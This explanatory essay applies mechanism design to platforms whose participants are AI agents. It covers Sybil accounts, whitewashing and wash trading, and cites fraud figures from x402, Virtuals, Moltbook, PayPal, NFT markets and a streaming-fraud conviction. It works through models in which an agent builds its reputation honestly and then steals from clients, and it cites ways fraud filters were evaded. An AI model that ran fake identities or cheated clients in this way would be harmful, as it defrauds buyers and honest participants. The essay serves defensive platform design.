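# Mechanism design for trustworthy platforms when participants are AI agents

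## What changes when accounts and activity cost almost nothing to fake?

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into ratings, payments or allocations. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which "rules of the game" best attain a given objective, as described in *Mechanism design theory*, the Nobel Prize website's summary of the 2007 economics award.

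Online platforms use mechanisms for three purposes. They rate members so that buyers can choose between strangers. They pay for activity through sign-up bonuses, referral fees and rewards for early users. They also run markets, matching buyers with sellers or workers with tasks and setting the terms of the trade.

Most of the theory deals with people who misreport their preferences. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $100 but bids $70 to try to pay less. If someone who values it at $90 bids $80, the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The standard remedy is to choose rules that make honest bidding the most profitable strategy. This remedy assumes that each bid comes from a different bidder. But many websites ask new members only for an e-mail address, and a person with enough addresses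 can push an average rating almost anywhere.

Some vocabulary is needed for this. The principal is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts and gains from what they do. A principal may act through an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that buys, sells, reviews or submits work on a platform. Running an agent is not a fraud in itself, and neither is running several openly. The frauds are these:

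- A Sybil is one of several accounts that a single principal secretly runs. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, mention ticket resellers who use extra accounts to get round a cap on tickets per buyer.
- Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, as when an eBay seller with angry customers opens a fresh account.
- Wash trading means trading with oneself, or among one's own accounts, to fake demand or volume, as when a seller buys their own goods so that the listing shows sales.

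A mechanism is Sybil-proof if nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity. Writers on auctions call the same property "false-name-proof".

### When an extra account pays

An extra fake account is profitable when its reward exceeds the cost of creating and running it. Suppose a platform gives every new member a $10 sign-up bonus. If an extra account costs $12 in phone numbers and somebody's time, the principal loses $2 on each one, and nobody opens a second account for the bonus. If the cost falls to $0.50, each extra account makes a profit of $9.50, and a thousand make $9,500, even though the bonus rules are the same. The programme was safe at $12 because accounts were expensive, and its designers may never have noticed that they were relying on that cost.

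Often the reward per account depends on how many accounts there are, and then the comparison has to be made one account at a time. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, take a reward R that participants share in proportion to the identities they present. A principal with x identities, facing y identities that belong to others and paying c for each of their own, expects

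Rx/(x + y) − cx.

Suppose participants share a reward of R = 10, each identity costs c = 0.1, and there are y = 3 honest participants. A principal nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The second identity raises the principal's gross share from 2.5 to 4, so only a cost above 1.5 would deter the principal from adding it. The principal's net gain peaks at about 6.8 with 14 identities, beyond which another identity costs more than it adds. When the principal uses 14, the three honest participants together receive less than 1.8, compared with 7.5 if the principal had used one. If identities are free, the principal always gains by adding another.

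Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also observe that most theory assumes one of two extremes. Ordinary mechanism design implicitly treats the cost of a second identity as infinite, while the literature on false names largely treats it as zero. Real platforms fall between the two, and *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* offers a way to describe them. Each combination of application and attacker's goal has a critical value, and an attack is worthwhile once the value of the goal divided by the cost of an identity exceeds it. Two platforms with equally cheap accounts can therefore face quite different risks.

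### Which costs fall

Registration was already cheap before AI agents arrived. Many platforms text a code to new members to check that they have a phone, and vendors sell a way to receive those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that, over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. A fake account has other costs too, and verification sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, a buyer needs about five attempts per account. The $0.50 in the example above is still a realistic order of magnitude.

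Without a phone check, registration can happen in bulk. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied an open registry of AI agents and found 446 batch transactions on the Ethereum blockchain that created 15,607 agent identities, or about 35 per transaction.

The remaining expense was labour. Somebody had to write reviews that did not all sound like the same person, keep the accounts active between uses, and remember what each account had said. Language models do the writing, and agents can do the rest. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of reputation in agent markets, points out that software can now create, operate and coordinate many identities, which gives the old problem of cheap pseudonyms new importance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists reputation manipulation and wash trading among the things one agent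 could do with multiple identities.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which language models act as twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive principal runs up to nine of the sellers. Each of these identities has its own writing style and advertises poor cars as good ones. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3, the principal retires it and opens a new one, which starts with a rating of 0.8.

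The researchers scripted this scheme, so the experiment is evidence that such fraud is easy to automate, but not that agents would attempt it unprompted. Even when the principal ran nine of the twelve sellers, those nine took only 10–17% of revenue. But total trade shrank as buyers passed on more of the suspicious listings. Bids per round fell from roughly ten when three sellers were fraudulent to six when nine were.

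### Which costs do not fall

A $100 sale between two accounts with the same owner costs that owner only the platform's fee, because the $100 comes back, whereas money paid to an outsider is gone, however good the software that sent it. Rankings by sales volume are therefore weak, and *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rates a provider by the paths of payments that link it to a buyer's existing trusted network. *AgentValve* (2026), a protocol for authorising payments to unfamiliar agents, relies on the same difference between internal and external payments. New identities inside an attacker's own cluster do not raise the limit on what the attacker can obtain unless more capacity also comes in from outside the cluster.

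AI also does little to reduce the cost of obtaining a legal identity, because states issue passports and tax registrations. Cambridge's researchers attribute the much higher verification prices in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24) to the cost of SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Legal identity can still be bought, though. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account sellers, describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that had apparently already passed China's real-name check.

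A platform can also make new accounts wait before it trusts them. The wait delays an attacker and gives the platform more time to look for fakes, but it adds little to the cost per account once an agent does the upkeep, because the agent can age a thousand accounts at once. The shop that DomainTools describes also sold accounts that came with a thousand followers.

### Douceur's argument

John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a platform generally cannot limit each participant to one account. If it could, none of this arithmetic would matter. The paper considers a computer that deals with strangers over a network and has no trusted authority to identify them. Two strangers can directly convince it that they are distinct only by performing some task that a single stranger could not. The computer therefore has to test their resources, which it can do by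 demanding replies within a short time, asking each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or setting each one a computational puzzle.

The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ identities. For example, a puzzle that a phone can solve in the time allowed lets anyone with the computing power of a thousand phones create a thousand identities. The tests must also all happen at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same machine for one test after another and create an unlimited number of identities. Any platform that tests members one by one as they sign up has this weakness.

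Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not help much. If admission requires q vouchers, attackers who get q identities in by any means can vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each group of them and collect enough vouchers for several.

Excluding Sybils without an authority requires that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone validates all identities simultaneously across the whole system, and that more participants must vouch for an identity than there are bad participants. Douceur judged that no large system could meet these conditions and that designers could not justify assuming them. AI agents make equal resources even harder to assume, since one participant may be a person with a phone and another a company with a data centre full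 of agents.

Douceur's argument leaves trusted authorities as the remaining solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that such an authority must ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. Many systems also depend on an authority their designers did not deliberately choose. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on whoever allocated the addresses. A change in internet standards unrelated to storage could remove the protection. Phone verification similarly depends on the telephone company as its authority, and the Cambridge prices are a fair measure of how much that company's assurance is worth.

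Douceur's result concerns whether Sybils can get in, and leaves open whether they profit once inside. Conitzer and Yokoo take up that question by accepting that a person may take part several times and looking for rules under which doing so brings no benefit.

### x402 and ERC-8004

Much of the recent evidence on agents comes from two open systems. One is x402, a protocol for making payments inside ordinary web requests, named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". As Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, a program asks for a resource and the server answers with a price and a payee. The program then repeats the request with a payment authorisation attached, an intermediary checks and settles the payment, and the server delivers the resource. The buyer needs no account or subscription, so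 the exchange itself does not show whether two payments come from the same principal. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase created the protocol, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new body with 40 members had taken it over, with support for cards as well as stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency).

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company runs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis drafted it in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*), and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. One registry gives each agent a portable identity, and another records feedback from clients. A third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues had found no working deployment of it by mid-May. The deployed feedback registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can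 get round this by using a second address. The developers acknowledge in the specification's security notes that Sybil attacks remain possible, and Xiong and colleagues later flagged most reviewers as Sybils on all three blockchains they examined.

### Economic and detection-based defences

A platform can respond to cheap fakes in two ways. An economic defence is a rule that makes faking unprofitable even if nobody recognises the fake. A detection-based defence identifies fakes and removes or discounts them.

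The $10 bonus illustrates both. As an economic defence, the platform could replace the flat bonus with a refund of a tenth of the fees each member has paid. Ten accounts that pay $10 each would then get the same total refund as one account that pays $100, and anyone faking activity would lose 90 cents of every dollar they pay in fees. As a detection-based defence, the platform could keep the flat bonus and look for accounts that share a device, a payment card or a style of writing. The share of fakes it must catch depends on what an account costs. At $5 per account, fraud stops being profitable once the platform catches half the fakes before they collect the bonus, but at $0.50 it has to catch more than 95% of them.

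Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (2012), similarly distinguished "Sybil detection", which labels accounts as fake or genuine, from "Sybil tolerance", which limits what a person can gain from extra accounts without labelling anyone. The tolerance schemes they describe assume nothing about the cost of an identity, so cheaper accounts do not weaken them. They do assume that an attacker can form only a limited number of links with honest users, and an economic defence generally needs some such resource to stay scarce.

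Some rules belong partly to both kinds. A platform may require members to lock up a stake, which is money they can lose for misconduct. This raises the cost of every account, recognised or not, but the platform can take the money (known as slashing) only after somebody has established misconduct.

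## How much fraud do payments for activity attract?

Programmes that pay for activity attract a lot of faking, as we would expect if people fake activity whenever the reward exceeds the cost. Most of the available figures are rough, because they usually come from running a filter over public transaction records, and the filter relies on guesses about which accounts share an owner.

### Payments between agents on x402

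Payments through x402 settle on public blockchains, where anyone can count them, but published totals differ by up to a factor of 15. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains, and Artemis Analytics counted $1.6 million after removing wash trades.

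It would be wrong to conclude that 93% of the traffic was fake. The wash-trading filter explains at most the step from $3 million to $1.6 million, and even that step compares two firms' data. Levine attributes the larger gap, from $24 million to $3 million, only to the immaturity of the measurements. The $24 million looks too high in any case. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigations company TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million over the 16 months from May 2025, so a single month at $24 million would be almost half of everything. (Hodge counted only payments that went through known intermediaries on three blockchains, so some traffic may be missing.)

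According to Forkast, Artemis's filter flags self-dealing, in which one wallet is both buyer and seller, and payments in which the seller's money cycles back to where it came from. Forkast puts the artificial share at about half of transactions. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026) reports an average of 64% over the 91 days to 7 February 2026, with 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that projects cannot design their traffic around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the rules.

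This kind of filter misses a principal who funds the buying wallet from one exchange account and cashes out the selling wallet through another, because the blockchain does not record the connection between the two accounts. It can also flag honest payments, such as those a developer makes to test a service.

Jun describes a surge in payments that could have been either real use or fraud. In the second half of January 2026, Artemis's figures showed a jump in genuine transactions on the Polygon blockchain. Jun found in the raw data that 30 wallets, all new on 18 January, had made 92% of about 2.1 million payments. Almost every payment was for one cent and went to the same address. The wallets paid at a steady rate day and night, then almost stopped at the same time around 1 February. The recipient handled payments for a platform where agents buy data scraped from X, so one customer may have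 been running a large scraping job or a test, or somebody may have been inflating the platform's statistics. Public records don't show which explanation is right. The payments cost the wallets' owner only about $19,000, or nothing if the owner also controlled the receiving address.

Estimates vary with the filter used. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026), which publishes its rules, counted 48.9% of volume as real in early May. In July x402station (2026) flagged only 13.4% of the calls that services claimed to have received, but it acknowledges that it cannot see which wallets are linked. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.6 million, again about half. The ten-buyer minimum excludes legitimate new sellers who have fewer than ten customers, and a fraudster can meet it by using ten wallets.

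Spending through x402 is concentrated even after filtering. Visa, which commissioned a study with Artemis, gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million from x402's launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from the same collaboration and attributes about 90% of the spending to roughly 4,000 wallets.

An AI agent and a scheduled script leave the same record on a blockchain, so Hodge used two tests to estimate a range for the agents' share of payment volume. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in the ERC-8004 registry or payments to more than one seller. Of the screened volume, 0.6% passed the strict test and 7.5% passed the permissive one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million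 over 16 months. Hodge notes that an agent repeatedly buying one service at one price would fail both tests, so the true share could be higher.

x402 itself pays nobody for volume. The likely gains from faking it are indirect, such as a higher place in a ranking or a project that looks busier than it is. The faking is also nearly free, because the intermediary that settles a payment covers the blockchain's transaction fee. Since x402 has no central operator to withhold a reward, the main response so far has been in the statistics, with Visa and others publishing adjusted totals.

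### A bonus pool for agents that sell

Virtuals, a platform for launching AI agents with their own tokens, paid for sales directly. It offered up to $1 million a month to developers whose agents sell services through its commerce protocol, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals unveils $1M/month incentive program for ACP-integrated builders* (2026).

The evidence of abuse is a complaint by a pseudonymous user, degenpepe7, titled *Add wash trading detection*. For each of about 657 active agents, degenpepe7 divided the number of distinct buyers by the number of transactions. Around 90% of the agents had a ratio below 0.1, which degenpepe7 labels suspicious or worse. Some of the highest-revenue agents had thousands of transactions and only one or two buyers.

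The 90% figure probably overstates fraud. An honest agent with 20 regular customers who each buy 50 times has a customer-to-sales ratio of 0.02, so it would count as a wash trader under the complaint's test. Thousands of sales to one or two buyers are harder to explain without fraud, although an agent could have a single large client.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. It became famous in early 2026, partly for its size. The security company Wiz found a key in the site's code that opened the entire production database, so it could compare the advertised membership with the records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner.

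Registration involved no payment, but the number of registered agents brought Moltbook attention and was easy to increase. Wiz found no limit on the rate of registration, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. Moltbook also had no way to check that an agent was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

The ratio does not show how many of these agents were Sybils, and an average of 88 agents per owner could come from a few owners with huge numbers of agents and thousands with one each. The error was to count registrations as independent participants. Karma may be no more reliable. One record that Wiz published is for an agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers, and outsiders could edit posts until Moltbook fixed the vulnerability.

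Moltbook's maintainers fixed the database in stages, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them. Wiz's timeline of the fixes does not include a limit on registrations.

### PayPal's sign-up bonuses

PayPal has offered a bonus like the $10 one in the previous section's example. In 2021 it wanted to reach 750 million active accounts, so it offered people $10 to open one (Finextra, *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were 'illegitimate', shares plummet*). Bot farms opened many of these accounts.

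PayPal (2022) told investors on 1 February 2022 that it had found 4.5 million accounts it believed were illegitimately created, and linked them to its greater use of incentive campaigns. The figure comes from PayPal's own review of its accounts, so it is better evidence than an outsider's filter, though only PayPal could see the data. John Rainey, then the chief financial officer, called the number immaterial next to a base of 426 million accounts, of which it is about 1%. But it equals 35% of the 12.9 million accounts that PayPal had expected to add in the last quarter of 2021, and without those accounts the company missed its target. If each fake account collected $10, together they cost PayPal $45 million.

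The campaigns also brought in real customers, but Rainey said that those who joined for an incentive used PayPal less and left sooner, and that PayPal did not earn back what it had spent on them. PayPal cut back the campaigns, gave up its goal of 750 million accounts and forecast 15 to 20 million new accounts for 2022, down from 49 million in 2021. Payments Dive (2022) reports that PayPal shifted its marketing towards getting existing customers to use the service more.

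### Tokens for trading

Cryptocurrency projects often reward early users with free tokens. Several marketplaces for NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item, often a picture) based these rewards on trading volume. Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* explains the usual fraud. A trader sells an NFT back and forth between two of their own wallets at the highest price they can fund, and profits if the reward tokens are worth more than the transaction fees. Some of these traders lost money, but the others' profits significantly exceeded those losses.

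Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2* estimates that a small percentage of users generated over $30 billion in wash trades, almost 45% of all NFT trading volume on Ethereum. The share was 98% at LooksRare and 85% at X2Y2, two marketplaces that paid users rewards for trading. At Blur, which was about to give away its own tokens, Dune flagged only about 11%. Readers doubted that figure. Dune's filter may have missed Blur's wash traders, or a promised giveaway with unknown terms may attract less wash trading than a published reward for each trade.

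### Michael Smith's streams

The best record of a fraudster's costs and returns comes from a criminal case. Music services pool their revenue each month and divide it among rights holders, mostly in proportion to plays. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), charged a North Carolina musician with exploiting this system from about 2017 to 2024. Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator, uploaded them, and had bots play them.

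Smith estimated his income from the bots in an e-mail that the FBI obtained and the music trade publication CMU (2024) reported. He had 52 cloud accounts that each ran 20 bots, and each bot played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the 661,440 daily plays would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. That is about $95 a month per bot. A subscription costs the same however much its owner listens, and Smith reduced the price by grouping bots under family plans, according to Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog 'defrauds' streaming services of $10 million*. Prosecutors alleged that about $1.3 million of the proceeds went back into funding the accounts. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that the operation later grew to as many as 10,000 bots at a time.

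Smith used the songs to get past fraud checks. Hundreds of thousands of daily plays would have stood out on one album, but spread over 200,000 songs they came to about three per song. Law360 quotes a 2018 e-mail in which Smith asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of streams" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies.

A distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw the music, but Smith denied everything and the payments continued for six years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The total came to $8,091,843.64. The payments may have continued partly because the streaming services did not bear the loss. A service shares out the same pool of money whether or not some of the plays are fake, so Smith's payments came from other musicians' shares, and the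 bots' subscriptions even brought in revenue. PayPal, by contrast, was spending its own money on fake accounts, and it changed course within about a year.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). He also agreed to return the $8 million. According to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), he was the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States. Cooke says that services and distributors now use technical checks and verify customers' identities, while regulators and industry groups pursue companies that sell fake streams.

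### How much of this did AI agents cause?

Very little of this fraud can be shown to involve AI agents. PayPal's bot farms and most of the NFT wash trading came before language models could run accounts on their own. Wash trading an NFT takes two wallets and a short script, and so does buying from one's own agent on Virtuals. Moltbook's registrations needed only a script running in a loop. Hodge could attribute at most 7.5% of the screened volume on x402 to agents, even though they might be expected to dominate there.

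In Smith's case, the clearest example of AI making a difference, AI made the songs, but the bots were older automation that people had to look after. Law360 reports that Smith paid workers in the United States and abroad for "labor-intensive" data entry and told a co-conspirator to invent names and addresses. An agent could now do much of that work, so a similar scheme would probably cost less today. These cases don't show how much less, and the shares of fake activity above mostly date from when fakery still took some human effort.

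### Counts that the payee can produce alone

PayPal paid for accounts, the NFT marketplaces for trading volume, the streaming services for plays and Virtuals for sales. In each case, the recipient could raise the count without persuading anyone else to do anything. Bug bounties and ratings of agents have the same weakness when rewards depend on the number of reports or reviews.

Choosing a different count does not necessarily help. One proposal, from the complaint about Virtuals, is to rank agents by distinct buyers instead of transactions, but a seller who buys from themselves can open many wallets and appear to be many buyers. Smith had already evaded a similar rule. The services watched for too many plays per song, so he spread the plays over more songs.

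PayPal later began judging its campaigns by the revenue and operating income that new customers brought in over the following months. This was a sounder approach because a fake account can raise PayPal's revenue only by paying PayPal. The same idea would have ruined Smith's business, because if each subscriber's fee had gone only to the artists that subscriber played, a bot could never have earned more than its own subscription fee.

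## Does reputation still discipline an agent that can start again under a new name?

The frauds described so far collect rewards for activity. Reputation guards against another kind, in which a seller takes a buyer's money and delivers bad work or none. Suppose a principal's agent would earn $100 a month in fees for the next year, but the principal could instead keep $500 of the clients' money this month. If nobody hires the agent after the theft, the principal loses $1,200 in fees to gain $500, so honesty pays better. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, describe this as the basic way repeated dealing restrains sellers whose effort buyers cannot observe. Reputation works only if other buyers learn of the cheating and the seller cares enough about future sales.

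The seller must also be unable to abandon its name. If the principal can open a new account for free and do as much business next month, the theft costs only this month's $100 fee. The principal gains $400 overall and can repeat the theft.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation can survive when names are free. In its model, players pair up at random in each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get 0 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1. Everyone can see every name's full record, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them, so the average stay is 1/α periods.

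If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous period. A player who breaks the rules gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period if still present, so breaking them is worthwhile only if the player is more likely than not to leave before then.

This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it again. The players could instead agree to end cooperation for good if anybody cheats. That would deter cheating, but a single mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and that there are enough players for somebody to make one in almost every period.

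In the arrangement that survives, called "paying your dues", veterans cooperate with each other but cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A newcomer who does so for one period becomes a veteran. Changing names now carries a penalty, because the participant has to go through that period again.

The dues need only cancel the gain from cheating, which is 1. With probability 1 − α, the cheat is still around in the next period, now as a newcomer. Meeting a veteran then costs the cheat 2, because the veteran cheats them instead of cooperating. Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because a veteran could have exploited that newcomer. The average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If veterans collect dues in a fraction q of periods, cheating stops being profitable when

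q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

When a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans have to collect dues in about 58% of periods. The average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period, so the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. If a fifth leave each period, it loses 11%. Letting participants change names freely therefore does more harm in markets with high turnover.

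Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where people make mistakes. Veterans must on average be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and come back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to take from newcomers. The newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, which widens the gap by 3 and wastes only 1. Starting newcomers on small transactions and working up to large ones wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

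Charging dues only after periods with a lot of cheating would be fairer, because genuine newcomers would usually escape them. But in a large population, one person's cheating hardly changes the total, so it would hardly change the dues that person expects to pay.

*The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion with a second model, of which strategies survive in an evolving population. Players who copy their partner's last move cannot survive against whitewashers, who cheat and then return under new names, unless identities cost enough. Players who judge partners by their records can defeat whitewashers, but only by rarely cooperating with strangers, which lowers the average payoff.

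Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various ways. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to veterans at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a record had to send their card first. In the simulated used-car market of Karten and colleagues, new sellers started with a good rating, so there were almost no dues and the fraudulent principal gained immediately by dropping a bad name.

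Dues are harder to enforce when one principal runs many agents. Friedman and Resnick assume that each player has one name at a time and a random partner. On a platform where members choose whom they deal with, a principal's veteran agents could collect the dues from its newcomers, and the principal would lose nothing overall. Dues can deter a principal only if they go to outsiders or to the platform.

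### Entry fees and lifetime identifiers

An entry fee turns the dues into a cash payment. Newcomers can then expect decent treatment from the start, and the fee isn't wasted because somebody else receives it. Unlike a bond, which a member forfeits for misconduct, a fee doesn't require anyone to judge who misbehaved.

However, the same fee matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population where a tenth of players leave each period and rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of staying and having to pay the fee again, so the fee must be at least 111 to deter them. Poor players would never join at that price, because their whole stay is worth only 10. A marketplace for agents could face the same choice between a fee too small to stop a well-funded fraudster and one too large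 for a hobbyist with a single agent.

Returning the fees to existing members does not solve this. People who expect to leave soon would not recover what they paid, and others would stay just to collect their share.

The second remedy is what Friedman and Resnick call a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each person at most one for a given arena, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. People can still join under an ordinary name, but others assume that anyone who does is a cheat, so everyone who means to behave chooses the permanent identifier. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, and full cooperation is possible again regardless of people's wealth.

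Members can remain anonymous under this scheme because the intermediary certifies each identifier without seeing it. It does this with a blind signature, which is like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows who has received an identifier but not which one. Defining the arena broadly makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets others connect activities that a person may want to keep separate.

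This solution assumes that the intermediary can recognise somebody who has applied before. Douceur left the same task to a trusted authority, and the methods for doing it have their own problems.

### Names that change hands

A permanent name is less of a commitment if its owner can sell it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, in a market where clients cannot see changes of ownership. Firms always trade names in this model, and it has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. A good name attracts clients whoever owns it, so a bad firm also has a reason to buy one. In a later version of the model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

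The resale price of a name can encourage honesty. An owner about to retire has no future fees to lose but still has a reason to protect the name, because a ruined one will not sell. However, *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008) finds that trade in names may reduce what a good reputation earns its owner before retirement.

Publishing every change of owner may not end the trade in names, but it may help competent firms get the good ones. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that clients may go on trusting a name even after they have seen it sold. But when sales are public, competent firms can set themselves apart through the names they buy, which they could not do in Tadelis's model.

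ERC-8004 registers each agent as an NFT, so an owner can sell an agent together with its history. The blockchain shows that transfer, but it would not show a sale of the private key that controls the owner's wallet, or that the owner had replaced the model behind the agent with a cheaper one. In both cases, buyers would be judging one service by ratings that another had earned. Tadelis's assumption that changes are hidden is therefore reasonable for agents, even on a public ledger.

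However, starting again still costs money when names can be bought. A thief who buys established names ruins one with each theft and has to buy another. If newcomers face substantial dues, an established name should cost about as much as the dues it saves.

### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli's *Tempting the Agent* splits reputation into two assets, the agent's score (F) and the length or "maturity" of its record (M), both measured from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. Each asset is worth more when the other is high, and neither attracts business alone. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M. An agent with a score of 0.9 has a volume of 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.19 if its maturity is 0.04.

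In each period, the principal chooses between honest work and a one-off theft. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of volume, and the principal decides how much to spend on quality, which affects the score in later periods. Theft takes a share θ of the volume, but the agent must then rebuild its reputation.

A cheat can rebuild its reputation under the old name, with a lower score but the same long record, or under a new name with almost nothing. Gatta and colleagues show that theft is more attractive to an established agent if part of its old reputation survives. A platform that only marks down a cheat's score therefore deters theft less than one that makes the cheat start over. In this model, a new agent attracts hardly any clients, so starting over is already a penalty, which is why the result doesn't contradict Friedman and Resnick's view of starting over as the danger.

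An agent with a better reputation has more fees to lose, but it can also steal more. The paper's illustrative numbers show how the second effect can outweigh the first. Theft takes 70% of volume, the fee is 6%, restarting costs 0.05, and income one period later is worth 90% as much as income now. A new identity has a volume of 0.01, compared with a maximum of 1.

In the simplest case, a single job hardly changes an agent's reputation, so its volume v stays constant. Honest fees are then worth 0.06v/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6v, over the agent's life. Theft is worth 0.7v minus about 0.045, which is the cost of restarting less what the new identity will earn. At a volume of 0.2, honesty brings 0.12 and theft 0.095. At a volume of 0.8, honesty brings 0.48 and theft about 0.515. Theft becomes more profitable above a volume of about 0.45, so a principal with these incentives would build up an agent honestly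 past that point and then steal.

Temptation rises with reputation in this example because theft takes 70 cents of each extra dollar, while a lifetime of fees on that dollar is worth only 60 cents today. If the fee were 8%, those fees would be worth 80 cents, and temptation would fall as reputation improved. In general, temptation rises with reputation when the share stolen, θ, is greater than f/(1 − β), and falls when it is smaller, where f is the fee and β is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. This rule is less reliable when reputations change quickly. In simulations that gave each period's feedback more weight, temptation no longer rose at every level of reputation.

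Whether reputation deters theft in this model depends heavily on how clients treat newcomers. Suppose a new identity could attract a tenth of the top agent's business instead of a hundredth. Stealing every period under a fresh name would then bring in 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.02 a period, compared with 0.006 from honest work. Even the most reputable agent's principal would do better to steal too, since one large theft followed by repeated small thefts under new names is worth 0.83, while honest fees are worth only 0.6. The paper does not work through this case, but these results follow from its formulas. They suggest that a marketplace that gives unknown agents a generous start needs some other deterrent.

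### How large a stake stops theft

*Tempting the Agent* examines a stake as the deterrent. The principal stakes a share *s* of the entrusted volume and loses it after a theft. Locking up money also costs the principal *a* per dollar per period, because the principal could have used it elsewhere. Restarting after a theft has a fixed cost *κ*.

The paper first compares what the two choices pay in the current period. Theft brings in (θ − s)v − κ. Honest work brings in fv − asv, leaving aside what the work itself costs. Setting the two equal and dividing by v gives

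θ − s − κ/v = f − as,

and solving for s gives the smallest stake at which theft no longer pays more in that period:

s = (θ − f − κ/v)/(1 − a).

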